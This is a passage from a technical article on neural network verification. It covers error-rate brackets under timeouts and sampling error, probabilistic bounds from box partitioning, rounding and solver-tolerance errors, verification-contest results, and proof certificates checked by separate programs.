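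This is a different network, so its bracket is not a better estimate for the original. But a developer who can deploy either network can choose the one with a proved upper limit of 18.26% instead of 30.81%. Removing 90% of the first layer's weights narrowed the bracket further, to 17.97%–18.76%, but raised the upper limit. For a safety claim, a narrower bracket is useful only if it lowers the upper limit.

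### How wide brackets are now

Current verifiers are much faster than those of 2017, but wide brackets remain common on harder problems. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies changes limited by their total Euclidean size, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Standard bound propagation gives loose bounds for such changes because it encloses the possible values in each layer in a box much larger than the rounded set it contains. The paper's method keeps more of the set's shape.

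The paper reports accuracy under attack and verified accuracy. Subtracting these from 100% gives the lower and upper bounds on the error rate, respectively. The table compares the new method, combined with branch and bound, against β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method behind the winner of the 2026 contest. Both had 150 seconds per image.

| Network | Bracket, new method | Bracket, β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
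| ConvSmall, MNIST | 15.5% | 15.5% to 83.5% |
| CNN-small ADV, MNIST | 1.5% to 3.5% | 1.5% to 97.5% |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 27.5% to 29.5% | 27.5% to 94% |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 36.5% to 51% | 36.5% to 87.5% |

The β-CROWN results show almost nothing about the robustness of CNN-small ADV, while the new method narrows its error rate to within two points. Both columns use the same network and images, so a wide bracket can reflect the verifier more than the network.

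The ConvSmall and ConvLarge networks were also easier to verify because their training limited how quickly their outputs can change. CNN-A-Adv was not trained this way, and even the new method leaves 14.5% of its images unresolved. Some of these are probably vulnerable, because the lower bound on the number of vulnerable images comes from an attack, and attacks tend to miss borderline cases.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, found a similar dependence on the verifier for a different kind of change, where an attacker may alter up to five pixels by any amount. An MNIST-sized image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. On fully connected networks, their verifier proved 87.2% of the candidate cases, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier verifier.

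Time limits also vary. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. The total can't exceed six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes per query if there are 100 queries. So brackets from different studies are hard to compare unless readers know the verifier and time limit behind each one.

### Adding sampling error

Each bracket so far describes a particular set of test images, but a safety case is usually about images the system has not yet processed. If the test images are a random sample of those, the error rate in the wider population will differ somewhat from the rate in the sample, even when the verifier has resolved every test image.

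The two kinds of uncertainty add up in a simple way: a confidence limit goes outside each end of the bracket. With an upper end U from n images, an approximate one-sided 95% limit is

U + 1.645·√(U(1 − U)/n).

For SDP_d-MLP_A, U is 0.3081 and n is 10,000, which gives an upper end of 31.6%. The same calculation lowers the lower end from 14.36% to 13.8%. Sampling therefore adds about 1.3 points to a bracket already 16.45 points wide.

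Statisticians call this kind of problem partial identification, a field that the economist Charles Manski did much to establish. A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range. For example, if 10% of people in a survey say yes, 70% say no and 20% don't reply, the share who would say yes is between 10% and 30%. Dropping those who didn't reply gives 12.5%, which is correct only if they would say yes at the same rate as the rest.

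Manski advises reporting first what the data establish without assumptions about the missing answers, and then showing how much each added assumption narrows the range. A timeout is like a missing answer, except that more computation may still supply the answer. Under this approach, a report could include the 17.2% for SDP_d-MLP_A, but only after the bracket and next to the assumption that produces it.

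In 2004, Guido Imbens and Manski worked out how far beyond the ends a two-sided confidence interval has to reach. They wanted an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time, wherever in the bracket that value lies. Let Δ be the width of the bracket, s the larger of the standard errors of its two ends, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The interval extends C standard errors beyond each end, where C solves

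Φ(C + Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95.

If the bracket has no width, C is 1.96. If it is many standard errors wide, C falls to 1.645, because sampling error could then push only the nearer end of the interval past the true value. The bracket for SDP_d-MLP_A is about 36 standard errors wide, so 13.8% to 31.6% serves as a two-sided 95% interval for its error rate.

The calculation also shows whether more images or more computation would reduce the uncertainty. For SDP_d-MLP_A, testing more images would barely help, since the unresolved share would remain even with an infinite test set. For LP_d-CNN_A, the verifier has resolved every image, so only testing more images could narrow the 95% interval of about 4.0% to 4.8%.

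The range for CNN-A-Adv should account for both timeouts and sampling error. Chiu and colleagues report results in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 images. At that size, sampling error widens the range from 36.5%–51% to roughly 31%–57%, contributing almost as much to the total width as the timeouts do.

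## Measuring how much of the input space has been verified

Verifiers can also preserve partial progress on a single property by recording how much of the input region they have settled. The verifier splits the region into boxes, each defined by a range of values for every input variable. A box is proved if every input in it satisfies the property, refuted if every input in it violates the property, and open if the verifier has shown neither. This record can be far more informative than a dual bound, because a single open box can keep the bound below zero even if the verifier has proved the property on 97% of the region.

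Give each box a weight equal to the probability that an input falls inside it. The weights add up to 1, and

weight of refuted boxes ≤ probability of violation ≤ 1 − weight of proved boxes.

The width of this bracket is the total weight of the open boxes. The formula resembles the one for error rates on a test set, but it has no sampling error because the weights come from a known distribution.

### Proved, refuted and open boxes

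The small network from the earlier worked example shows how the bracket narrows. With c = 0.45, its margin is

m(x) = 0.45 − relu(x + 0.5) + relu(x), for x from −1 to 1.

A yes-or-no verifier would stop at the first counterexample, such as x = 0, where the margin is −0.05. To find out how common violations are, suppose that every x is equally likely and keep halving the open box:

- Split at 0. From 0 to 1 the margin is −0.05 everywhere, so this box is refuted, with a weight of 50%.
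- Split the rest at −0.5. From −1 to −0.5 the margin is 0.45, so this box is proved, with a weight of 25%.
- Split the rest at −0.25. From −0.5 to −0.25 the margin is at least 0.2, which proves another 12.5%.

The remaining 12.5% is undecided, so the probability of violation lies between 50% and 62.5%. The exact figure is 52.5%, since the margin is negative for every x above −0.05. To count a box as violating, the verifier needs an upper bound on the margin that is negative across the whole box, because a single counterexample has zero probability.

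Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, automate this procedure with an algorithm called ProbabilityBounds. Its inputs are the network, the property, a probability distribution over the network's inputs, and the number of boxes to process at once. It begins with one box and the trivial bounds 0 and 1, then repeats four steps:

1. Select the open boxes with the greatest weight.
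2. Bound the margin from below and above in each of them, using bound propagation.
3. Close every box where these bounds show that the margin is positive throughout or negative throughout, and update the two bounds on the probability.
4. Halve each remaining box along one input, preferring the input whose split should tighten the margin's bounds most.

Closed boxes never reopen, so the bracket never widens. Boetius and colleagues prove that it contains the true probability after every round, so both ends are anytime bounds. They also prove that the two ends converge if inputs with a margin of exactly zero have a total probability of zero. The convergence proof covers a close variant of the splitting rule that worked best in their experiments, but not the rule itself. With that faster rule, a user can still trust the bracket but has no guarantee that its ends will converge.

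### Counting unsafe inputs

An earlier paper, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), aimed for an exact count. It defines the violation rate as the share of allowed inputs that violate a property. Its exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether each box of inputs contains any that violate the property and any that satisfy it. If the box contains both, the method halves it and checks each half. Otherwise, the box needs no further checking.

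They also show that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. On small networks with two inputs, the exact count took more than three hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

The faster method, CountingProVe, gives a bound that is not certain to hold. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the region at their median, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until it can count the violating inputs in the remaining part exactly in a fraction of a second, then scales the result up to the whole region. It divides each estimate by 2^β, so that the chance of exceeding the true rate is below 2^(−β). It repeats the whole procedure t times and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all t estimates are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the chance of that is below 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

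Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit. The paper states a confidence of at least 99% for the resulting interval. However, either limit could be wrong, so the argument guarantees only about 98.4% confidence that both hold.

A violation rate does not show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes in the input space. The method uses sampling instead of proof. It tests 3,500 random inputs in each box and labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property, or unsafe if all of them violate it. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and tests each half, down to a minimum size.

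Suppose that more than 0.5% of a box violates the property. The chance that 3,500 random inputs all miss the violations is then below

0.995³⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000024.

Even over 10,000 boxes, the chance that more than 0.5% of any "safe" box is unsafe stays below 0.1%, which is the basis for the method's stated confidence of 99.9%. The "safe" boxes may still contain some violations.

On one collision-avoidance network, ε-ProVe labelled 97.47% of the region safe. The violation rate could still be as high as about 3.02%, because violations could fill the remaining 2.53% of the region and the guarantee allows for them in 0.5% of the safe boxes. The true rate is probably much lower, since an estimate from a million random samples was about 0.75%.

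Boetius and colleagues compared ProbabilityBounds with ε-ProVe on the rule that "clear of conflict" must never score worst, a rule Katz and colleagues had judged too strict. The comparison treated all inputs in the region as equally likely. The table gives violation rates for three of the networks, with running times for ProbabilityBounds and ε-ProVe in brackets. The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a later counting program.

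| Network | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour | Exact rate | ε-ProVe upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

The run time needed depends on the claim. For network 4,3, ten seconds are enough to prove that the violation rate is below 3%. An hour is enough to prove that it is below 2% and to disprove that it is below 1%. None of these results requires the exact count, which took almost nine hours on more powerful hardware.

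Sampling can give a tighter limit in less time. On network 4,9, ε-ProVe found a limit of 0.73% in 20 seconds, while ProbabilityBounds had reached only 1.55% after a minute. ProbabilityBounds was both faster and tighter in 13 of the 36 cases compared. Its limits are certain if the underlying bounds are sound, whereas ε-ProVe's have a small chance of being wrong and must allow for some violations inside the boxes it labels safe.

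Work on enumeration often reports coverage, which is easy to mistake for the share of the input space that has been verified. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) defines coverage relative to the set that the method is looking for. A method with 95% coverage of the unsafe set has therefore not necessarily verified 95% of the input space. If 2% of the space is unsafe, the method has missed unsafe inputs that make up 0.1% of the space. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) illustrates 95% coverage in this sense. Its method needs fewer rounds of verification and retraining because it enumerates whole unsafe regions during training, rather than the individual counterexamples that an adversarial attack would supply.

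### Volume and operational use

If all inputs are equally likely, a box's weight is its share of the input space's volume. But inputs in service are rarely spread so evenly. Aircraft follow common routes and procedures, for example, so some combinations of distance, angle and speed occur much more often than others. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in service the operational profile.

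Suppose that a verifier leaves 2.5% of the volume open, but the open boxes cover common situations and account for 10% of operational use. The other figures in this example are also invented:

| | Share of volume | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| Refuted | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Open | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Probability of violation | 0.2% to 2.7% | 0.1% to 10.1% |

If the safety case claims that at most 5% of inputs in service violate the property, the volume figures appear to prove the claim, but the use figures leave it undecided. Although both sets of figures come from the same network and proofs, the volume figures apply only to inputs drawn evenly from the region.

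More computation could settle the claim if it is applied to the most heavily used boxes. Suppose the next run proves half of the open volume. If those boxes account for 2% of use, the upper limit falls only to 8.1%, whereas if they account for 8%, it falls to 2.1%, which proves the claim. ProbabilityBounds selects boxes by weight, so giving it the operational profile makes it prioritize the boxes with the most use.

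An engineer who doesn't know the full profile may still be able to limit how uneven it is. If no part of the region is used more than K times as heavily as its volume would suggest, then

open share of use ≤ K × open share of volume.

With K = 4, an open volume of 2.5% can account for at most 10% of use. The refuted and open boxes together take up 2.7% of the volume, so without any other information about the profile, K must be below about 1.85 to support the 5% claim in the example.

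In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each one, and weight the results by the operational profile, which is how often each cell occurs in use. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. They also estimate the profile, because in practice it is seldom known exactly. Proved upper and lower bounds on the probability depend on the profile too. If the assumed profile is wrong, the proofs for individual boxes remain valid but the bounds on the probability may not.

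The weights don't have to represent frequency. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, let users assign higher weights to dangerous conditions, so that a rare but serious situation can count for more than a common, harmless one. Their tool, PREMAP2, estimates the weighted shares from random samples and checks whether enough of the samples matter. For weights w, the effective number of samples is

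(Σw)² / Σw².

If 20 of 2,000 samples have equal weight and the rest have none, the effective sample size is 20, which is far too small for a precise estimate.

No way of weighting the inputs helps against an attacker who can choose among them. If a sticker on a road sign can fool a classifier, it matters little that only 0.1% of possible stickers would do so. Upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation are evidence about inputs that arise independently of the network's weaknesses, but a claim that the network withstands attacks needs a proof covering every input the attacker could choose.

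### Verified regions in practice

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, applied the partition idea to a neural network that approximates an avionics function. The aim was to bound the network's error on inputs outside its training data. Such bounds are usually statistical, holding only at a given confidence level, but the company's method proves them.

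The method divides the input space into regions of different sizes. For each region, the property to prove is that the network's error stays below a set threshold at every point. A solver then tries to prove each property by abstract interpretation, which is incomplete, so a failed proof does not show that the error is too large. Where a proof fails, the method samples or generates new data and divides the region more finely, using heuristics to keep the amount of new data small.

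Clavière reports that the company verified the avionics function in this way. If such a process stopped early, it would leave a map showing where the error limit holds and where it remains unproved. The method is meant for functions with few inputs, each within known limits.

The map could also be useful after deployment. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance associated with the SAFE-SCAD project on shared control in self-driving cars, Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as guards while the system runs. They first group the data into clusters whose members all have the same label. For each cluster, a verifier finds a distance from the centre within which the network provably gives that label. The system can then check whether a new input lies inside one of these regions, or pass the regions to a safety controller as a measure of confidence in the network's prediction.

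In the invented example, a guard would use the network's output only in the proved boxes, which account for 89.9% of use, and pass the other 10.1% to a fallback. If the proofs and the guard are correct, the network can no longer cause a violation of the property. The open share of 10.1% then becomes the rate at which the system relies on its fallback, and the system's safety depends on how well the fallback handles those cases.

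Checking whether an input lies in a box takes only a few comparisons, and the list of boxes can be small. For the network on which ε-ProVe labelled 97.47% of the region safe, the list had 2,462 boxes. With five inputs, each box needs ten numbers, so at four bytes per number the list would take up about 100 kilobytes. But those boxes would make an imperfect guard, because ε-ProVe judged them safe by sampling rather than by proof.

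### More inputs, more boxes

Every method that divides the input space into boxes becomes harder to use as the number of inputs grows. The boxes that stay open longest lie along the boundary between inputs that satisfy the property and inputs that violate it. Halving the sides of these boxes roughly halves the open volume. With d inputs, however, it also multiplies their number by about

2^(d − 1).

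The worked example has one input (d = 1), so it never had more than one open box. As a rule of thumb, assuming a smooth boundary and equal splits, each halving of the open share takes about 16 times as many boxes with five inputs and about two million times as many with 22. On collision-avoidance network 4,3, ProbabilityBounds took 360 times as long to make the bracket 4.4 times narrower, which is close to what the rule predicts for five inputs. On the other two networks in the table, the bracket narrowed faster than the rule predicts.

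Boetius and colleagues also tested the limits of their verifier, PV, which uses ProbabilityBounds. They trained small networks to predict income from census data and checked a fairness property while increasing the number of inputs. Four inputs had 38,000 possible combinations of values, and eight had 2.4 billion. PV solved every case with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but with eight it exceeded the one-hour limit.

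The guarantee for ε-ProVe also weakens with more inputs. The method places its boxes on a grid, so it can lose up to one grid step at each side of a safe region. If the region is 10 steps wide along each input, at least 80% of each width remains. With five inputs, the guaranteed share of the volume is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and with 22 inputs it is 0.7%. Actual results can be much better. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 64.72% of the input region safe, while sampling estimated that 67.59% was safe.

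Splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs helps with larger networks, as it does in ordinary verification. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) compared the two approaches on networks from the 2025 verification contest. Each method had two minutes to decide whether a property holds with at least 95% probability under random input noise. PV, which splits the input space, decided 92% of the queries about collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, while the two versions of BaB-prob, which split on ReLUs, decided about 48%. On image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, PV decided 7% and the better version of BaB-prob decided 57%.

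The hard part of this approach is calculating the weights. A box has simple sides, so its probability is easy to compute exactly for many distributions. A split on a ReLU can cut the input space at an angle, which produces regions with complicated shapes. Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities of these regions by random sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. The bounds on the network's output are still proved, but the final probability is no longer certain.

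PREMAP2 also uses samples to estimate the size of the region it verifies. Björklund and colleagues used it on patch attacks, in which an attacker controls a small rectangle of a colour image. The patches ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, or 27 to 108 input values. The tool can be stopped at any time and still give a region in which every patch pattern provably leaves the classification correct. With 2,000 samples, the 90% confidence interval for the region's share of all patch patterns was less than one percentage point wide on most tasks. An engineer could report such a region as proved, but would have to report its size as an estimate.

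## Whether the reported bound can be trusted

Every bracket so far depends on the verifier's individual results being correct. False dual bounds are the main danger because they are much harder to catch than false counterexamples. In the test of SDP_d-MLP_A, for example, the verifier proved 6,919 of the 10,000 images robust. If 1% of those proofs were false, the upper end of the error bracket would be 31.5% instead of 30.8%.

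A reported bound can be wrong for four main reasons: the computer rounds numbers, the solver accepts small violations of its constraints, the verifier has a bug, or the deployed code computes something slightly different from the network that the verifier analysed.

### Rounding and tolerances

Machine-learning libraries normally compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives an example of the rounding errors that can result. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of one that needs more computation, is defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. At x = 15 the computer gets 0.9375, which is correct. At x = 15.00000286 the answer should be very slightly higher, but the computer gets 0.93749994 because it rounds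 the denominator up. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would prove that SoftSign never decreases, even though the program's output does.

Solver tolerances are usually a larger source of error. A solver that works in floating-point arithmetic can't satisfy its constraints exactly, so it accepts any solution that comes close enough. Gurobi, a commercial solver that several verifiers use, has a default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Suppose a network's smallest margin is 10⁻⁷, so the property is true. The solver looks for an input with a margin of at most 0, but accepts one with a margin of up to 10⁻⁶. It therefore accepts the input with a margin of 10⁻⁷ and reports a violation that doesn't exist.

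The same tolerance can also produce a false proof. If the solver reports a dual bound of 10⁻⁷ that may be too high by 10⁻⁶, the true minimum could be as low as −9 × 10⁻⁷, which would be a real violation. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit such errors. They found misclassified images inside regions that a complete verifier had declared robust.

These errors matter most when a bound barely clears its threshold. A yes-or-no verifier closes each leaf as soon as its bound rises above zero, so a finished proof may depend on very thin margins. A partial bound of −0.15, used to support a claim that tolerates −0.2, has a margin of 0.05, so it can be numerically safer than the finished proof.

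### What the 2025 contest found

The contest's scoring (10 points for a correct answer, −150 for an incorrect one and zero for a timeout) was the same in 2025 as in 2026, and it discourages guessing. A tool that is right with probability p gains on average

10p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. A tool that is less sure than that does better to answer "unknown".

To decide which answers were incorrect, the organisers had to replay the counterexamples, and this caused an unexpected problem. As Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants, some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when replayed, and the other allowed it to miss by up to 10⁻⁶. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th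 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give these counts of incorrect results or missing counterexamples, along with the number of proofs credited to each tool:

| Tool | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, 10⁻⁶ tolerance | Proofs credited, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 → 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 → 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 → 728 |
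| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 → 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 → 1,072 |

The more lenient rule produced more errors because the leniency applied only to counterexamples. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to back it up with a valid counterexample. If the counterexample narrowly fails on replay, the other tool's proof stands, but if the organisers accept it anyway, every tool that proved the property is marked wrong. The table fits this explanation, since each tool lost as many proofs as it gained errors. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, lost 382 proofs.

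The 433 reclassified proofs may not all be false. Some of the near misses may be real violations that rounding hid during the replay. Others may be like the input with a margin of 10⁻⁷, which satisfies the property but falls within the tolerance. The choice of rule changed the ranking only by swapping fifth and sixth place, but it multiplied SobolBox's error count by eight.

### The 2026 rules and results

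For the July 2026 contest, the organisers dropped the general tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a valid counterexample to the relaxed version. Under the new rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers replay it with a fixed software version. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't count against tools that proved the property. The replay still uses rounded arithmetic, so the verdict on a borderline case is now reproducible but may be wrong.

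Eight of the thirteen tools had errors in the main track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

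Agate's developer traces its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. Such an error is fairly harmless, because replaying the counterexample exposes it. The published counts don't separate these cases from false proofs, which would undermine a safety case. NeuralSAT and nnenum had error rates below the contest's break-even point of 6.25%, so they gained points overall. A safety engineer would probably want a much lower rate than one error in 25 or 30 answers.

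The counts may also be too low. Unless the organisers know the right answer in advance, they learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the counterexample, the false proof earns 10 points. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave 3,108 correct answers and had no recorded errors. That is a good record, but it partly depends on how well the other tools searched for counterexamples.

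### Tests with known answers

Some benchmarks avoid this problem because they are designed so that the correct answers are known in advance. One contest benchmark converts 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks whose correct verdicts follow from the formulas. Another, SoundnessBench, deliberately includes counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Every query in its 2025 version had such a counterexample, so any claimed proof indicated a bug.

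The stress test by Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach. All 225 of its main cases were meant to be robust, so any reported violation was an error. Marabou reported five false violations, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, since several tools failed when the allowed change was 99.9% of the smallest change that alters the label. They found that smallest change by mixed-integer optimisation. If the solver also had tolerances, it is slightly less certain that the cases closest to the boundary are robust than that the rest are.

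Robust cases can't expose a false proof, so the researchers also built cases that were definitely not robust. These revealed a more serious fault in a popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name. An image classifier with ten labels can fail in nine ways, one for each wrong label, and a verifier should claim a proof only after ruling out all nine. In one preprocessing step, this verifier returned the result for whichever label it had checked last. If the network could mistake a 3 for an 8 but not for a 9, and the verifier checked 9 last, it would wrongly declare the network robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

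No numerical safeguard would have caught this, because every individual calculation could have been right. Comparing bounds with actual runs of the network is a partial defence that takes little compute. ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, checks whether the values it observes on sample inputs stay within its computed bounds. A single value outside them proves that something is wrong. The same check works on a finished report. If any known input has a margin below the dual bound, the bound is false.

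### The verified model and the deployed code

A verifier usually analyses a network stored in ONNX, an exchange format that lists the layers and weights. Manino and colleagues point out that this format leaves out details that affect the network's output. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, and fast convolution methods add their own rounding errors. Some hardware also runs networks with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. According to the paper, such differences are large enough to invalidate many of the verifiers' proofs.

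One possible remedy is to verify the code itself, using tools that already check ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They already knew the right answers, either from exhaustive testing or from how they had built the cases. On average, the tools were correct on 11% of the cases, incorrect on 3% and inconclusive on about 86%.

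About one in five verdicts was therefore wrong. Under the network contest's scoring, the average tool would lose 3.4 points per case. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh barely helped.

For now, a more practical approach is to verify the ONNX model and subtract an allowance for the difference. Suppose that, for every input in the set, each score from the deployed code is within η of the model's score. A margin is the difference between two scores, so a dual bound D for the model gives

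deployed margin ≥ D − 2η.

With η = 0.001, a bound of 0.05 becomes 0.048 and a bound of −0.15 becomes −0.152, so both are almost as useful as before. A bound of 10⁻⁷ becomes negative and no longer proves anything. Establishing η is difficult because proving it requires a rounding-error analysis of the deployed code. Running both versions on many inputs and taking the largest difference only tests it.

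### Repairing a bound after the solver has run

Optimisation researchers have studied solver errors for longer. In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published a small integer program, containing only small whole numbers, on which many leading solvers failed. They also showed how to turn a solver's approximate result into a bound that is certain to hold.

Suppose that a linear program minimises g·v, subject to constraints Av ≥ h and limits l ≤ v ≤ u on each variable. Along with its answer, the solver returns a list of multipliers λ, one per constraint, which show how the constraints combine to give the bound. For any λ with no negative entries, let r = g − Aᵀλ be the part of the objective that the combination fails to match. Then

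g·v = λ·(Av) + r·v ≥ λ·h + Σⱼ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ).

The right-hand side is a valid bound even if the solver's multipliers are slightly wrong. Poor multipliers only make the bound weaker. The user calculates it once, rounding down at every step, which takes far less work than solving the program.

In the earlier false proof, the solver reported a bound of 10⁻⁷ after treating a leftover entry r = −10⁻⁶ as zero. If the variable for that entry can range from 0 to 1, the formula subtracts 10⁻⁶ and returns −9 × 10⁻⁷, so the proof fails. If the variable can range from 0 to 1,000, the formula subtracts 0.001. The method therefore works well only when every variable has reasonably tight limits.

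Bound propagation has a similar advantage, because any permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound. A user who saved those values could recompute a leaf's bound with safe rounding, as long as the limits on each ReLU's input were also safe. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs, which most of the fastest verifiers use.

### Certificates and checkers

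Safe rounding doesn't protect against bugs. To guard against those, the verifier can write out its proof as a certificate, which a separate and much simpler program checks. This is based on Farkas' lemma: if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative multipliers gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0.1 ≤ 0. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector.

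The worked example with c = 0.6 has a very short certificate. Its margin is 0.6 − a + b, where a and b are the outputs of the two ReLUs, and a counterexample would need 0.6 − a + b ≤ 0. The solver split on the first ReLU, which gave two leaves:

- In the inactive leaf, a ≤ 0 and −b ≤ 0. Adding both to the counterexample condition gives 0.6 ≤ 0.
- In the active leaf, a − x − 0.5 ≤ 0 and x − b ≤ 0. Adding both to the condition gives 0.1 ≤ 0.

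All the multipliers are 1, so the Farkas vector is (1, 1, 1) at both leaves. To check the certificate, a program replays the tree:

1. It confirms that every split covers both states of a ReLU, so that no inputs are missing.
2. At each leaf, it collects the constraints from the network, the property and the splits above that leaf.
3. It multiplies the constraints by the numbers in the Farkas vector, adds them up in exact fractions, and confirms that the result is a contradiction.
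4. It accepts the proof only if every leaf passes.

The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. Rounding errors or bugs in the verifier may cause the checker to reject a true result, but they can't make a correct checker accept a false one.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, and knew of no earlier network verifier that produced them. Marabou also tightens the limits on individual units during its search, so each certificate includes small proofs of those limits. On the collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced certificates in almost all cases, which added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a certificate usually took much less time than solving the original query.

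Later work has tried to make the checker more trustworthy and to extend certificates to other methods. Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, where they could also prove the checker correct. In 2025, members of the NeuralSAT team published a method for generating and checking proofs, and another group showed how to certify a result obtained on a simplified version of a network. The network contest doesn't yet require proofs that a property holds, though its organisers call this a long-term goal. The equivalent contest for ordinary software is further along. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers both verifiers and programs that validate other tools' results.

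Integer programming has a more general format, VIPR, which Kevin Cheung, Ambros Gleixner and Daniel Steffy introduced in 2017. A VIPR file lists the original constraints and then derives new ones from them, one line at a time. Each new line combines earlier lines, rounds a result that must be a whole number, opens a branch with an assumption, or joins two branches that led to the same conclusion. Exact solvers, such as a version of the open-source solver SCIP, can produce these files. These solvers run much of the computation in fast floating-point arithmetic and use safe bounds or exact fractions where rounding errors could affect the result. They are generally slower than ordinary solvers, but they accept ReLU networks written as mixed-integer programs.

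A certificate covers only the network and property that the checker reads, so the checker will not catch a mistake in how the property was written down. The certificate also describes the model in exact arithmetic, so the allowance η is still needed.

### Certifying an unfinished tree

Marabou produces a certificate only when it has ruled out every counterexample, so a run that times out produces none. A solver could in principle still certify the bound it has reached. At each open leaf, the certificate would need multipliers that prove a lower bound on the margin instead of a contradiction. The checker would then verify every leaf and take the smallest bound.

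Suppose that the run in the worked example stops after closing the inactive leaf, before it has computed a new bound for the active one. The active leaf can keep the bound from before the split, which follows from three constraints: a ≤ 0.75(x + 1), b ≥ x and b ≥ 0. With multipliers of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, they give

0.6 − a + b ≥ 0.6 − 0.75(x + 1) + 0.75x = −0.15.

The unfinished tree therefore certifies a margin of at least −0.15 everywhere and at least 0.6 for every x up to −0.5. The second bound means the same file can also support a claim about how much of the input space the verifier has settled.

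Existing checkers may be able to check a partial bound without a new format. A dual bound of −0.15 is a complete proof that no input has a margin of −0.2 or less. If the user states that weaker property as the query, every leaf yields an ordinary contradiction, and a checker built for finished proofs can confirm it. VIPR is more direct because its files can state a bracket, meaning a lower and an upper limit on the optimum, as the result to prove.

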